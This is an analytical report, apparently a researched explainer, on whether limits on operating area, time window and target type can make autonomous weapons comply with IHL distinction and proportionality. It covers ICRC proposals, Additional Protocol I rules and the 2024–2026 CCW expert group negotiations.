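# Can limits on area, time and target type make an autonomous weapon comply with distinction and proportionality?

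## What does the law ask of an attacker, and what does a bounded autonomous weapon do?

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, mainly against incoming missiles, radars and warships, and ordinary landmines also fit the definition. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether the newer kinds need their own rules, mostly at meetings under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

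Several governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favour allowing an autonomous weapon to strike only within a certain area, for a certain time and against certain types of target, all set by a person before activation. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets a different test. Each attack must strike a military objective, spare protected people and cause no excessive harm to civilians in the circumstances at the time. The question is whether a weapon that stays within its limits will also meet this test.

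### From activation to strike

The definition above is essentially the one in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper. Pacholska (2022) notes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that the American wording is almost the same. The ICRC's version excludes autopilots, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked, and software that only advises a commander. It does not require artificial intelligence, so a weapon triggered by a spring under a pressure plate qualifies.

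*Target Profiles*, a 2019 paper by the British non-profit Article 36, breaks the mechanism into steps. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, sound, weight or a radar return. A computer or a simple mechanism compares the measurement with the target profile, a generalised pattern that represents a target. If the two match and no other condition in the system prevents it, the weapon strikes without anyone looking at the sensor data first. Unlike a howitzer gunner, who chooses where and when to strike, the person who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, and the place and time of the strike depend on what the sensors detect.

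A weapon's target profile can match more than its intended targets. A typical anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but it explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, including children, shepherds and large dogs. An anti-vehicle mine set at about 150 kilograms responds to fewer things, but a farmer's tractor can still set it off. By contrast, a weapon tuned to the acoustic signature of individual enemy ships may respond to almost nothing else.

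Designers cannot simply make every profile narrow, because a narrow profile misses real targets whose signatures differ slightly from it. A broad profile, however, includes things that nobody meant to hit. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines. A commander may send it after armoured vehicles, but civilian cars with warm engines also fit the profile.

The word "selects" can mislead. Pacholska stresses that existing autonomous weapons match emissions, shape or trajectory against a library of patterns that people have compiled, rather than choosing targets freely. The American Phalanx, a ship's close-in defence gun, works this way when it picks out an incoming missile and times its fire. People decide the class of target in advance, and the sensor match determines which member of that class the weapon hits.

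The user therefore acts without facts that an attacker would normally have. According to the ICRC, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, exactly when and where it will happen, or who else it will harm. An operator may be watching and able to step in, but the weapon does not need the operator's approval to strike. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), people can decide to use force further in advance than with other weapons, and they base that decision on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike.

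### What each limit does

The operating area is the space in which the weapon's sensing can lead to a strike. A geofence, a virtual boundary that the system checks against its own position, often enforces this limit. The area can be much smaller than the weapon's range, since a drone may fly a long way and search only a small area at the end of the flight. The limit helps because the commander needs to know only about the people and objects inside the area, though that knowledge becomes less detailed as the area grows.

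A time window limits how much the commander's information can age while the weapon is active. Suppose someone surveys a road, judges that only military traffic uses it, and activates the weapon. With every further hour, that judgement is more likely to be out of date. The delay before the window opens also matters, because a ten-minute window that opens a day after the survey relies on day-old information. Article 36 therefore treats closeness in time between the human judgement and the weapon's search as a separate requirement.

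Limits on target type work differently because the commander approves a category, such as "enemy tanks", but the weapon uses a heat or radar pattern that tanks usually match. Mistakes are less likely when the category includes only objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and warships, than when it includes ordinary trucks or buildings.

Other limits support these three:

- **Number of strikes.** If a profile has some chance of matching the wrong thing, every additional strike is another chance for that to happen. The size of the warhead matters too, since a large blast harms whatever is standing nearby.
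- **Situations of use.** A commander can restrict the weapon to places without civilians, or take steps to keep them out. The CCW's rules already require this for certain landmines, which troops may lay only inside a marked, fenced and monitored perimeter.
- **Self-deactivation.** The weapon shuts itself down or destroys itself when its time is up, even if the user has lost contact with it.

Limits on area, time and target type reduce the number of things that could happen after activation, which makes it easier to judge them beforehand. People still have to make that judgement and gather the facts for it. The advocacy group Article 36 makes this point about its own proposals, saying that limits on area and time allow people to have adequate information, but that someone still has to obtain it.

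### The rules on attack

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so a defensive gun that fires by itself is under the same rules as a bomber.

*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge may meet this test when a tank column is about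 to cross it but not a few days later. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use (Article 52(3)).

Distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks (Article 51(4)). An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

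*Proportionality* concerns attacks on lawful targets. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects (death, injury or damage) would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage.

*Precautions in attack* (Article 57) put both duties into practice. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize incidental harm, and refrain from attacks they expect to be disproportionate. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that harm to civilians would be excessive.

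Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. An attacker may not target anyone who is in enemy hands, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

The Protocol had 175 ratifications by June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. Most of its content still applies to these states as customary law. Els Debuf, who led the ICRC's work on the subject, told the Charity & Security Network that a rule backed by widespread, representative and virtually uniform practice binds a state whether or not that state has formally accepted it. The usual reference for such rules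 is a 2005 ICRC study, which lists 161 of them and took almost ten years, according to Milanovic and Sivakumaran's *Assessing the Authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study*. The table matches the treaty articles to the study's rule numbers.

| Duty | Additional Protocol I | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | Arts 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 |
| Launch no indiscriminate attack | Art. 51(4) | 11–13 |
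| Launch no disproportionate attack | Art. 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| Take constant care to spare civilians | Art. 57(1) | 15 |
| Verify the target | Art. 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm | Art. 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | Art. 57(2)(b) | 19 |
| Give effective advance warning where possible | Art. 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Spare people hors de combat | Art. 41 | 47 |

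Customary law also extends some duties to civil wars. In *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, the online edition of a chapter from the study, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find that state practice establishes proportionality in both international and non-international conflicts. The presumptions that apply in cases of doubt have a less certain basis in custom. The ICRC attributes them to the Protocol and describes the wider duty only as one to assess whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack. A state that is not party to the Protocol may therefore not be bound by the presumptions in the same form.

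### The gap between the limits and the law

Suppose a commander activates a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its sensors find a match, over ten kilometres of road behind enemy lines. It may attack for one hour, and its only permitted target is a model of utility truck that enemy infantry use to reach the front. After forty minutes, a truck of that model enters the area and the weapon destroys it. The weapon has kept to its limits on area, time and target type, but the truck was carrying families out of a village under shelling. The commander had every reason to expect such traffic on that road.

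That strike is unlawful because the people on board were civilians and the truck was not contributing to military action at the time. The ICRC gives nearly the same example, warning that a weapon meant for repurposed utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It says that activating a weapon where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes is an indiscriminate attack.

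The limits in this example refer to position, clock time and a sensor pattern. These don't establish who was in the truck, what they were using it for or what military advantage destroying it would bring, and the lawfulness of the strike depended on those facts. A smaller area or a shorter time window would have made the families' arrival less likely, but their truck would still have looked the same to the sensor.

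### What the attacker could have known

The words "had every reason to expect" matter in that example because IHL does not judge an attacker by the outcome alone. The rules in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* reflect this. Proportionality concerns harm that "may be expected", and attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify targets. Feasible means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian as well as military. Article 41 protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat.

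Lawyers often trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated Norwegian Finnmark because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were in pursuit. After the war, an American tribunal acquitted him on that charge, judging him on the situation as it reasonably appeared to him. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, similarly concludes that a rocket attack that destroys civilian housing is not always indiscriminate, since an attacker's duties depend on the objectives, information and resources of the time.

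The ICRC holds that commanders must still do everything feasible to obtain information, and keep it up to date until the launch and, so far as feasible, during the attack. For *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Bruun, Bo and Goussac brought 27 legal experts together in Stockholm and asked what a user of an autonomous weapon needs to know. Their answer included which people and objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation, what affects whether and when it strikes, how its surroundings could disrupt it, how and when the user can intervene, and how likely it is to fail or misidentify a target. Asking only about the people and objects in the area would have led a commander to think of the families' trucks.

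It is unsettled how much uncertainty may remain after such questions. Bruun and colleagues found agreement that absolute certainty is not required, but the proposed standards vary: "reasonably certain", "sufficient assurance", or a good-faith assessment of the available information. They also note that arguments about foresight in war usually concern knock-on effects, such as what happens to a hospital when the power station goes down, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to foresee the direct effect, namely what the weapon will hit. Governments also disagree over whether the user must meet these duties only at activation or until the strike.

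### Breach or tragic mistake

Bruun and colleagues report an emerging common view that an unintended incident, such as one that kills civilians, does not violate the law if two conditions are met. It must result from a malfunction, error or mistake that no one willed or foresaw, and the party must have taken due care to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. They add that the exact standard of care is unclear.

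The theory behind this view is less settled than the view itself. Pacholska sets out two readings of distinction. The first treats the rule against attacking civilians as objective, so an attacker who hits them by honest mistake has still broken it. The second holds that "directing" an attack at someone implies intent, so an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake of fact has not broken the rule. Pacholska favours the second reading but concedes that its support is modest. That support consists mainly of a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a remark in a 2017 judgment of the English High Court that may not have been essential to the ruling, and the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

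Pacholska tests this with the example of a base near a front line, where an automated defence system flags a group approaching in the dark. They are villagers fleeing an attack, carrying machetes for protection, and they ignore the warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, the sentries wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska considers this tragic but not a breach if no further precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without human confirmation. Pacholska finds that this breaches both precautions and distinction, because someone could have checked but nobody did. The commander who used the system that way is at fault, and through the commander, so is the state.

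That result depends largely on the sentries. A drone circling far behind enemy lines has none, so the questions become what the commander could have found out beforehand and whether another weapon would have allowed a final check before the strike. On the second question, the ICRC insists that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that a different weapon would have made feasible.

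An attack can breach IHL without being a war crime, for which an individual can be prosecuted. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 staff and patients. The US military called it an accident, disciplined sixteen service members and concluded that no one had committed a war crime. Pacholska cites Kunduz as an example of what lawyers commonly regard as a violation of both precautions and distinction, since the crew's error followed from a failure to take feasible precautions. Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” in War* that calling an attack a mistake does not settle whether it was legal, and that several international courts have found recklessness sufficient for criminal intent.

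Much therefore depends on the facts before the strike. If the commander had watched the road for a day, seen only army traffic, had good reason to think the village empty and kept the window short, the deaths would probably count as a lawful mistake. The same strike on the only road out of a village under shelling is a breach. Repetition also matters. Hathaway and Khan drew on more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties and found that many errors followed patterns the military could have identified and corrected. They discuss AI systems only in a footnote, where they ask whether the law obliges a state to detect and correct such errors in those systems too. The question matters for target profiles because every weapon with the same profile will mistake the same kind of truck for a target. After the first such strike, the user can hardly call the next one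 unforeseeable.

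## Which limits do the ICRC and governments propose, and do they consider them enough?

The commander in the truck example set limits on area, time and target type. Armed forces have long put similar limits on weapons that fire without a further order, and the ICRC's proposals grew out of that practice. The ICRC now wants much more than these three limits. Governments have agreed on a weaker list, but they disagree about whether it is binding.

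### From existing practice to proposed rules

*Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for a CCW meeting, describes how armed forces control the defensive weapons that shoot down missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Such a weapon has one task and fires mainly at objects. Its users limit the area and time in which it operates autonomously and have procedures for switching it off. Some offensive weapons are less constrained. A loitering munition may search a wide area for a long time. An encapsulated torpedo waits underwater, where its user may be unable to send it an order to stop.

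These constraints, together with the weapons' technical characteristics, gave users what the ICRC called a certain degree of predictability. It warned that users could lose this predictability as weapons took on more complex tasks or moved into busier surroundings. The ICRC thought a stationary missile-defence system with a single task, one narrow type of target and a short period of operation might be predictable enough for its operator to be accountable for the results. It thought the conclusion could be very different for a mobile weapon that performs several tasks against different targets in a cluttered area.

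People control an autonomous weapon when they develop it and when they activate it, but they may have little or no control while it is operating. In its 2016 paper, the ICRC asked whether control at the two earlier stages could make up for this, but left that central question open. It also asked whether it is ethically enough for a person to set the parameters and deploy the weapon, or whether a person must judge each attack.

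On 12 May 2021 the ICRC took a position and recommended new legally binding rules. These would ban two kinds of weapon outright: those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force to people. For all other autonomous weapons it recommended a combination of measures:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature
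- limits on duration, geographical scope and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, such as ruling out places where civilians or civilian objects are present
- requirements for effective human supervision, and for timely intervention and deactivation

The additional measures address problems that remain after limits on area and time are set. If no civilians are present, the weapon cannot mistake them for targets or harm them incidentally. A supervisor who sees refugees entering the area can stop the weapon. The ban on unpredictable weapons covers systems for which limits would be little help, such as one whose machine-learning software keeps changing after activation. Its user would know where it may strike but not what it will strike there. The ban on targeting people rests on ethical grounds and on how quickly a person's legal protection can change.

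The ICRC's 2021 position used "such as" to introduce military objectives by nature, and places without civilians, as examples of limits. Its position paper of October 2025, reissued that December with an executive summary, turns these examples into requirements for new rules, which must restrict targets to "only" military objectives by nature and confine use to situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present. The paper also specifies that "scale" includes the number of strikes.

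The ICRC, however, loosened its position on supervision. In 2021 it asked for effective supervision and timely deactivation without qualification. In the later paper it asks for them "to the maximum extent feasible" and, where they are not feasible, accepts a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. A torpedo out of radio contact could meet the later wording but would struggle to meet the 2021 wording.

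Two restrictions in the 2025 list, if followed, would have prevented the loitering munition strike in the truck example, whatever the size of the area or the length of the time window. A utility truck is not a military objective by nature, and the commander had every reason to expect civilians on the road.

### Why the ICRC treats limits as necessary but not sufficient

The ICRC's view can be summarized as "limits are necessary but not sufficient". This is not a quotation, but the wording of the 2025 paper supports it. According to the ICRC, users must judge at activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, and they can do so only if strict constraints keep down the number of possible outcomes. It calls limits on duration, area, scale and situation "essential to enable the user to assess" whether the strikes will comply with the law. On this view, a person must still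 make that assessment, and if they find that some of the possible strikes would be unlawful, they may not activate the weapon, however small the area.

The ICRC's discussion of precautions gives the clearest evidence that limits are not sufficient. The ICRC says that the existence of technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not "in and of itself" fulfil the user's duty to take all feasible precautions. The passage is about equipment built into the weapon and does not mention geofences or timers, although they appear to be equipment of the same kind.

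The ICRC writes that instructions issued before an attack do not "on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues. Limits such as coordinates, an expiry time and a list of permitted targets are all such instructions.

Technical features still matter, because the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop.

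The ICRC also expects some risk of violations to remain after a user has applied every limit, and it describes the limits' purpose as reducing that risk. It sees "residual challenges" in applying the law even with a predictable weapon that attacks only objects. It considers the constraints that armed forces already apply "not uniformly effective". The wrong object can still trigger a strike, and an enemy may hack the weapon or feed its sensors false signals.

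Landmines are the ICRC's main historical example of limits that governments found insufficient. States first restricted mines in a CCW protocol of 1980. In 1996 they required certain minefields to be fenced and monitored, and limited how long some mines could stay active. A year later an overwhelming majority of states decided this was still not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The precedent has less force for weapons with more selective sensors, since a mine that reacts to any footstep has an unusually broad target profile. The ICRC allows for this difference by proposing to ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict those that target objects, much as states banned anti-personnel mines and left anti-vehicle mines legal.

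At the expert group's session in September 2026, the ICRC told governments that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC does not demand that a person approve each strike. In its view, then, limits must be accompanied by an assessment of the circumstances of each attack and, as far as feasible, a way to act if they change.

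### Existing law and new law

The ICRC describes its recommendations both as grounded in existing IHL and as "additional and complementary" to it. Each description is accurate for different recommendations.

The ICRC thinks some of the restrictions it proposes follow from rules that already bind states. It concludes from the ban on indiscriminate weapons that a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain is already unlawful, and it compares using one to firing blind. A user who activates a more ordinary autonomous weapon against enemy vehicles without knowing what else might trigger it commits an indiscriminate attack. Additional Protocol I also requires states to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them. The ICRC thinks a rigorous review should already lead states to impose many of the limits it proposes.

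Other parts of the list go further than current law. Proportionality permits some incidental harm, whereas the ICRC's rule would keep autonomous weapons out of any place where civilians are present. Similarly, a requisitioned truck can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers. The ICRC says it will be difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that the truck is still a military objective when the weapon strikes, and it proposes to exclude the whole category, though it does not claim that IHL forbids every autonomous strike on such a truck. This would rule out some lawful strikes, but a commander could apply the rule without predicting how the enemy will use its trucks.

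| Subject | What the ICRC derives from existing law | What it wants as a new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Unlawful if users cannot foresee and limit the effects | An express ban |
| People as targets | No attacks on civilians or people hors de combat | A ban on autonomous weapons that target people at all |
| Objects as targets | Each one must be a military objective at the time of the strike | Military objectives by nature only |
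| Area, time and number of strikes | Tight enough for the user to assess every possible strike | Express limits, without figures |
| Civilians nearby | No excessive harm, and all feasible precautions | Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present |
| Supervision | Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack where feasible | Supervision and deactivation as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

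The ICRC gives two main reasons for wanting a treaty even though much of its list of proposed limits has a basis in existing law. First, governments disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and agreed limits would settle that. Second, the ICRC says international humanitarian law "does not hold all the answers" to the humanitarian and ethical problems these weapons raise.

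Earlier treaties set similar limits. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Unlike that convention, the ICRC's proposal sets no numerical limit on scale.

### The governments' text

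Governments have worked on their version of the limits in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online guide to the talks, the group had already said in its 2023 report that states should limit target types, duration and scope. From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised between rounds of talks.

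The *Rolling text* (2025, version of 18 December) of the CCW's GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) states in its opening paragraph that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A state therefore could not avoid the rules by citing the limits it had programmed. The text prohibits the use of a weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Paragraph 7 lists five measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control suited to the context.

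Two of the five contain the limits. Paragraph 7B asks states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". It does not specify which types of target are acceptable, so a state could limit the type of target by confining its weapon to utility trucks.

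Paragraph 7E is more specific, asking states to limit operation to "a defined perimeter" and restrict the weapons' use to "military objects", to minimise the likelihood of harm to civilians. The ICRC later cited this paragraph as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the wording is looser. Additional Protocol I uses "military objectives", which includes a hotel full of troops. If "military objects" means the same thing, the restriction merely restates the law. If it means objects that are military in themselves, it rules out attacking the hotel and the utility truck. Even on the stricter reading, the paragraph would allow use near civilians, which the ICRC would not. The text also had no ban on weapons that target people.

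According to the remaining measures, states should place the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly altering its mission parameters without human intervention, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

All of this was provisional, because the group had agreed that no part would count as having consensus until the whole did. According to the peace organisation WILPF, Belgium warned governments at the group's March 2026 session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

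The draft final report of July 2026 no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), issued in August, calls the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations, but does not call it sufficient as a set of rules. It says that the removal of this restriction and the lack of a ban on targeting people "significantly undermine" the draft's effectiveness.

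The ICRC proposed adding to the list of measures "That the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature." To show what this restriction would prevent, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A second addition would have banned any weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC feared that without these additions the text would do little more than repeat IHL.

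### What the September session changed

The group held the final session of its 2024–2026 mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In the debate on the measures, the ICRC again asked governments to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The UN's transcripts of the session come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records, so they may contain errors in delegates' exact words.

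It also joined Portugal, Ireland, Egypt, Nigeria and Norway in asking to restore the words "number of engagements", which the chair had left out of a new proposal. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" arguably covered the point already, but wanted the text to give concrete guidance. Norway argued that limiting how many strikes a weapon may make before someone has to reauthorise it is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

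On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair said that the changes to the measures were mostly stylistic, except that one measure had been split in two, and that the draft was essentially in line with the 2023 report. In describing the revisions, the chair did not mention restoring the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

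The same draft no longer included a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations objected to the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair thought that "should" might weaken existing duties. Switzerland and Austria accepted the draft as a minimum basis but said it fell short of what they wanted.

All 128 states parties reached consensus on the night of 4 September, the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted report keeps a definition of the weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The final bargaining removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability,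 explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

Removing the requirements for predictability and reliability makes the limits less useful, because a list of permitted targets helps a user less if the weapon cannot be relied on to recognise them. In August the ICRC had said that governments must keep these requirements because they help put the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The general duty to comply with IHL remains, but the adopted text gives developers and users less guidance on how to meet it.

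The group decided by consensus, so a few governments could remove a provision that most others supported. The absence of a provision therefore doesn't show that most governments opposed it. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained in the preparatory committee a week later that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

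On the final day, the chair clarified how the definition of an autonomous weapon applies to bounded weapons before states approved it, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves identified the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category or class, and the system works out which objects within it to strike, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Under this reading, the loitering munition in the truck example is autonomous even though its commander named the exact model of truck.

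### Duties or options

Governments also argued over whether the measures, including limits on area, time and target type, are mandatory or a list that states may choose from. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC argued that all of the measures are required, though their details will vary from case to case. It pointed out that the requirements were already modest, since the text set no maximum area or duration. Some measures required only that a user be able to do something, such as deactivate the weapon, not that the user do it. The ICRC thought that making these requirements optional would leave them meaningless.

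Bangladesh similarly objected that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Pakistan did not want states to pick and choose from the list of measures, and asked that the text at least not call them optional if it could not make them mandatory. Norway was content with the chair's opening sentence because it neither made the measures mandatory nor called them optional.

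Canada, by contrast, wanted governments to choose measures to suit their circumstances. It said that the measures were not existing obligations and that a state need not apply them all. Israel called the measures practical tools, proposed the words "where appropriate", and said that South Korea, the United States and several other delegations shared its understanding. Israel also suggested either presenting the limits on scale only as examples or removing some of them.

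These governments did not argue that keeping to the limits makes a strike lawful. Canada and Israel both held that the weapon's use must comply with IHL, and they saw limits as one way to achieve that. The ICRC also insists on compliance with IHL, but considers the limits indispensable to it. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether limits are necessary. They came closer to disagreeing about whether limits are sufficient when they discussed what people must still be able to do after the weapon is activated.

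One draft sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. It said this may sometimes be true, but the duty of constant care can require a fresh assessment as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making the determination in good faith, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards.

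Singapore objected to a rival proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, which leaves a person no time to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control, only that someone be able to act on a judgement at the moment the law requires one. This answers Singapore's objection only in part. A commander can switch off an air-defence gun when a civilian airliner is due, but nobody can reconsider each shot.

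States agreed on the final report but still disagreed about its legal force. Just before the adoption, Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, said that the text created no new obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It said that the word "must" in the text only reflected duties that each state already had. Türkiye listed paragraphs containing "must" and did not include the one with the measures, but it added that the list was not complete.

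### The November mandate

The group's report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide, again by consensus, how to continue. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia had already told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

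Despite majority support, the states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the conference's final report, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early on 21 November, states decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*.

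Governments could restore the restriction to military objectives by nature during that drafting, but any one of them can block it. In the meantime, the agreed measures are not binding in themselves, so a commander has to limit an autonomous weapon's area, time and targets only as far as existing IHL or the commander's own government requires.

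## What can limits on area, time and target type guarantee?

Governments disagree about whether limits are compulsory. A more practical question for a commander who sets them is whether the weapon can stay within them and still make an unlawful strike. Part of the answer follows from logic, and a few calculations show how much of the rest depends on where the commander uses the weapon.

### When limits are enough

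Limits on area, time and target type permit an autonomous weapon to strike anything that matches its target profile inside the operating area and within the time window. They guarantee compliance only if every permitted strike that could really happen would be lawful.

The words "could really happen" matter because B also contains strikes that nothing will ever trigger. A profile built on the sound of a certain submarine might also match a certain fishing boat, but that does no harm if no such boat comes within range. The user therefore has to know what would trigger the weapon and which of those things might come within range. Article 36 thinks a commander could hardly excuse the destruction of civilian vehicles by saying that nobody knew they fitted the profile.

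The example of the families' truck showed that limits fix only position, time and a sensor signature, while the lawfulness of a strike also depends on status, civilian presence and military advantage. This problem remains even when the target is undoubtedly military. Suppose an enemy tank is at a crossroads at noon. Destroying it is lawful if the street is empty, but may well be disproportionate if forty people are queuing for bread beside it. The place, the time and the tank's signature are the same in both cases, so limits that permit one strike also permit the other.

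Tighter limits do not solve this problem. Even if a commander shrank the area to that one crossroads and the window to that one minute, the weapon would respond to both tanks in the same way. The limits guarantee a lawful result only if something else ensures that the queue will not be there.

The condition requires every strike in B to be lawful, but it doesn't require B to include every lawful strike. For example, a strike on a tank just beyond the geofence may be lawful but falls outside B. The commander loses an opportunity by forgoing such a strike but breaks no rule. Even a weapon with limits so tight that it never fires complies. Limits are therefore useful only if they rule out unlawful strikes and still allow strikes worth making.

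These guarantees assume that the weapon stays within its limits. If an enemy feeds it a false position, the geofence encloses the wrong area.

### The ICRC's test

The ICRC derives a legal duty from existing law that is nearly the same as this condition. It requires users, when they activate the weapon, to judge every possible strike across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. Users must also allow for all relevant changes they can reasonably foresee between activation and strike.

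The word "reasonably" makes the duty less strict than the logical condition, so a weapon can pass the ICRC's test and still kill civilians whom nobody could have expected. The law also does not settle how certain the user must be about each strike.

In another respect the test is demanding, because the ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack. Nineteen lawful strikes therefore do not excuse a twentieth that the user should have foreseen would be unlawful.

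The test applies at activation because the ICRC considers activation the start of an attack. People have to make the legal assessments, and activation is the last step that requires a person. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, reaches the same view for a different reason. From activation onwards, anything in the area that fits the profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it.

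On another interpretation, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 2019 American working paper which argues that activating a weapon might not be an attack. If so, the rules on attacks might start to apply when no person needs to be doing anything. That makes it harder to say who must carry out the assessment, whereas on the ICRC's reading it is the person who activates the weapon.

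### Three ways to meet the condition

SIPRI's study divides the available controls into those on the weapon's settings, those on its surroundings, and those on how people interact with it. Each type affects a different part of the condition.

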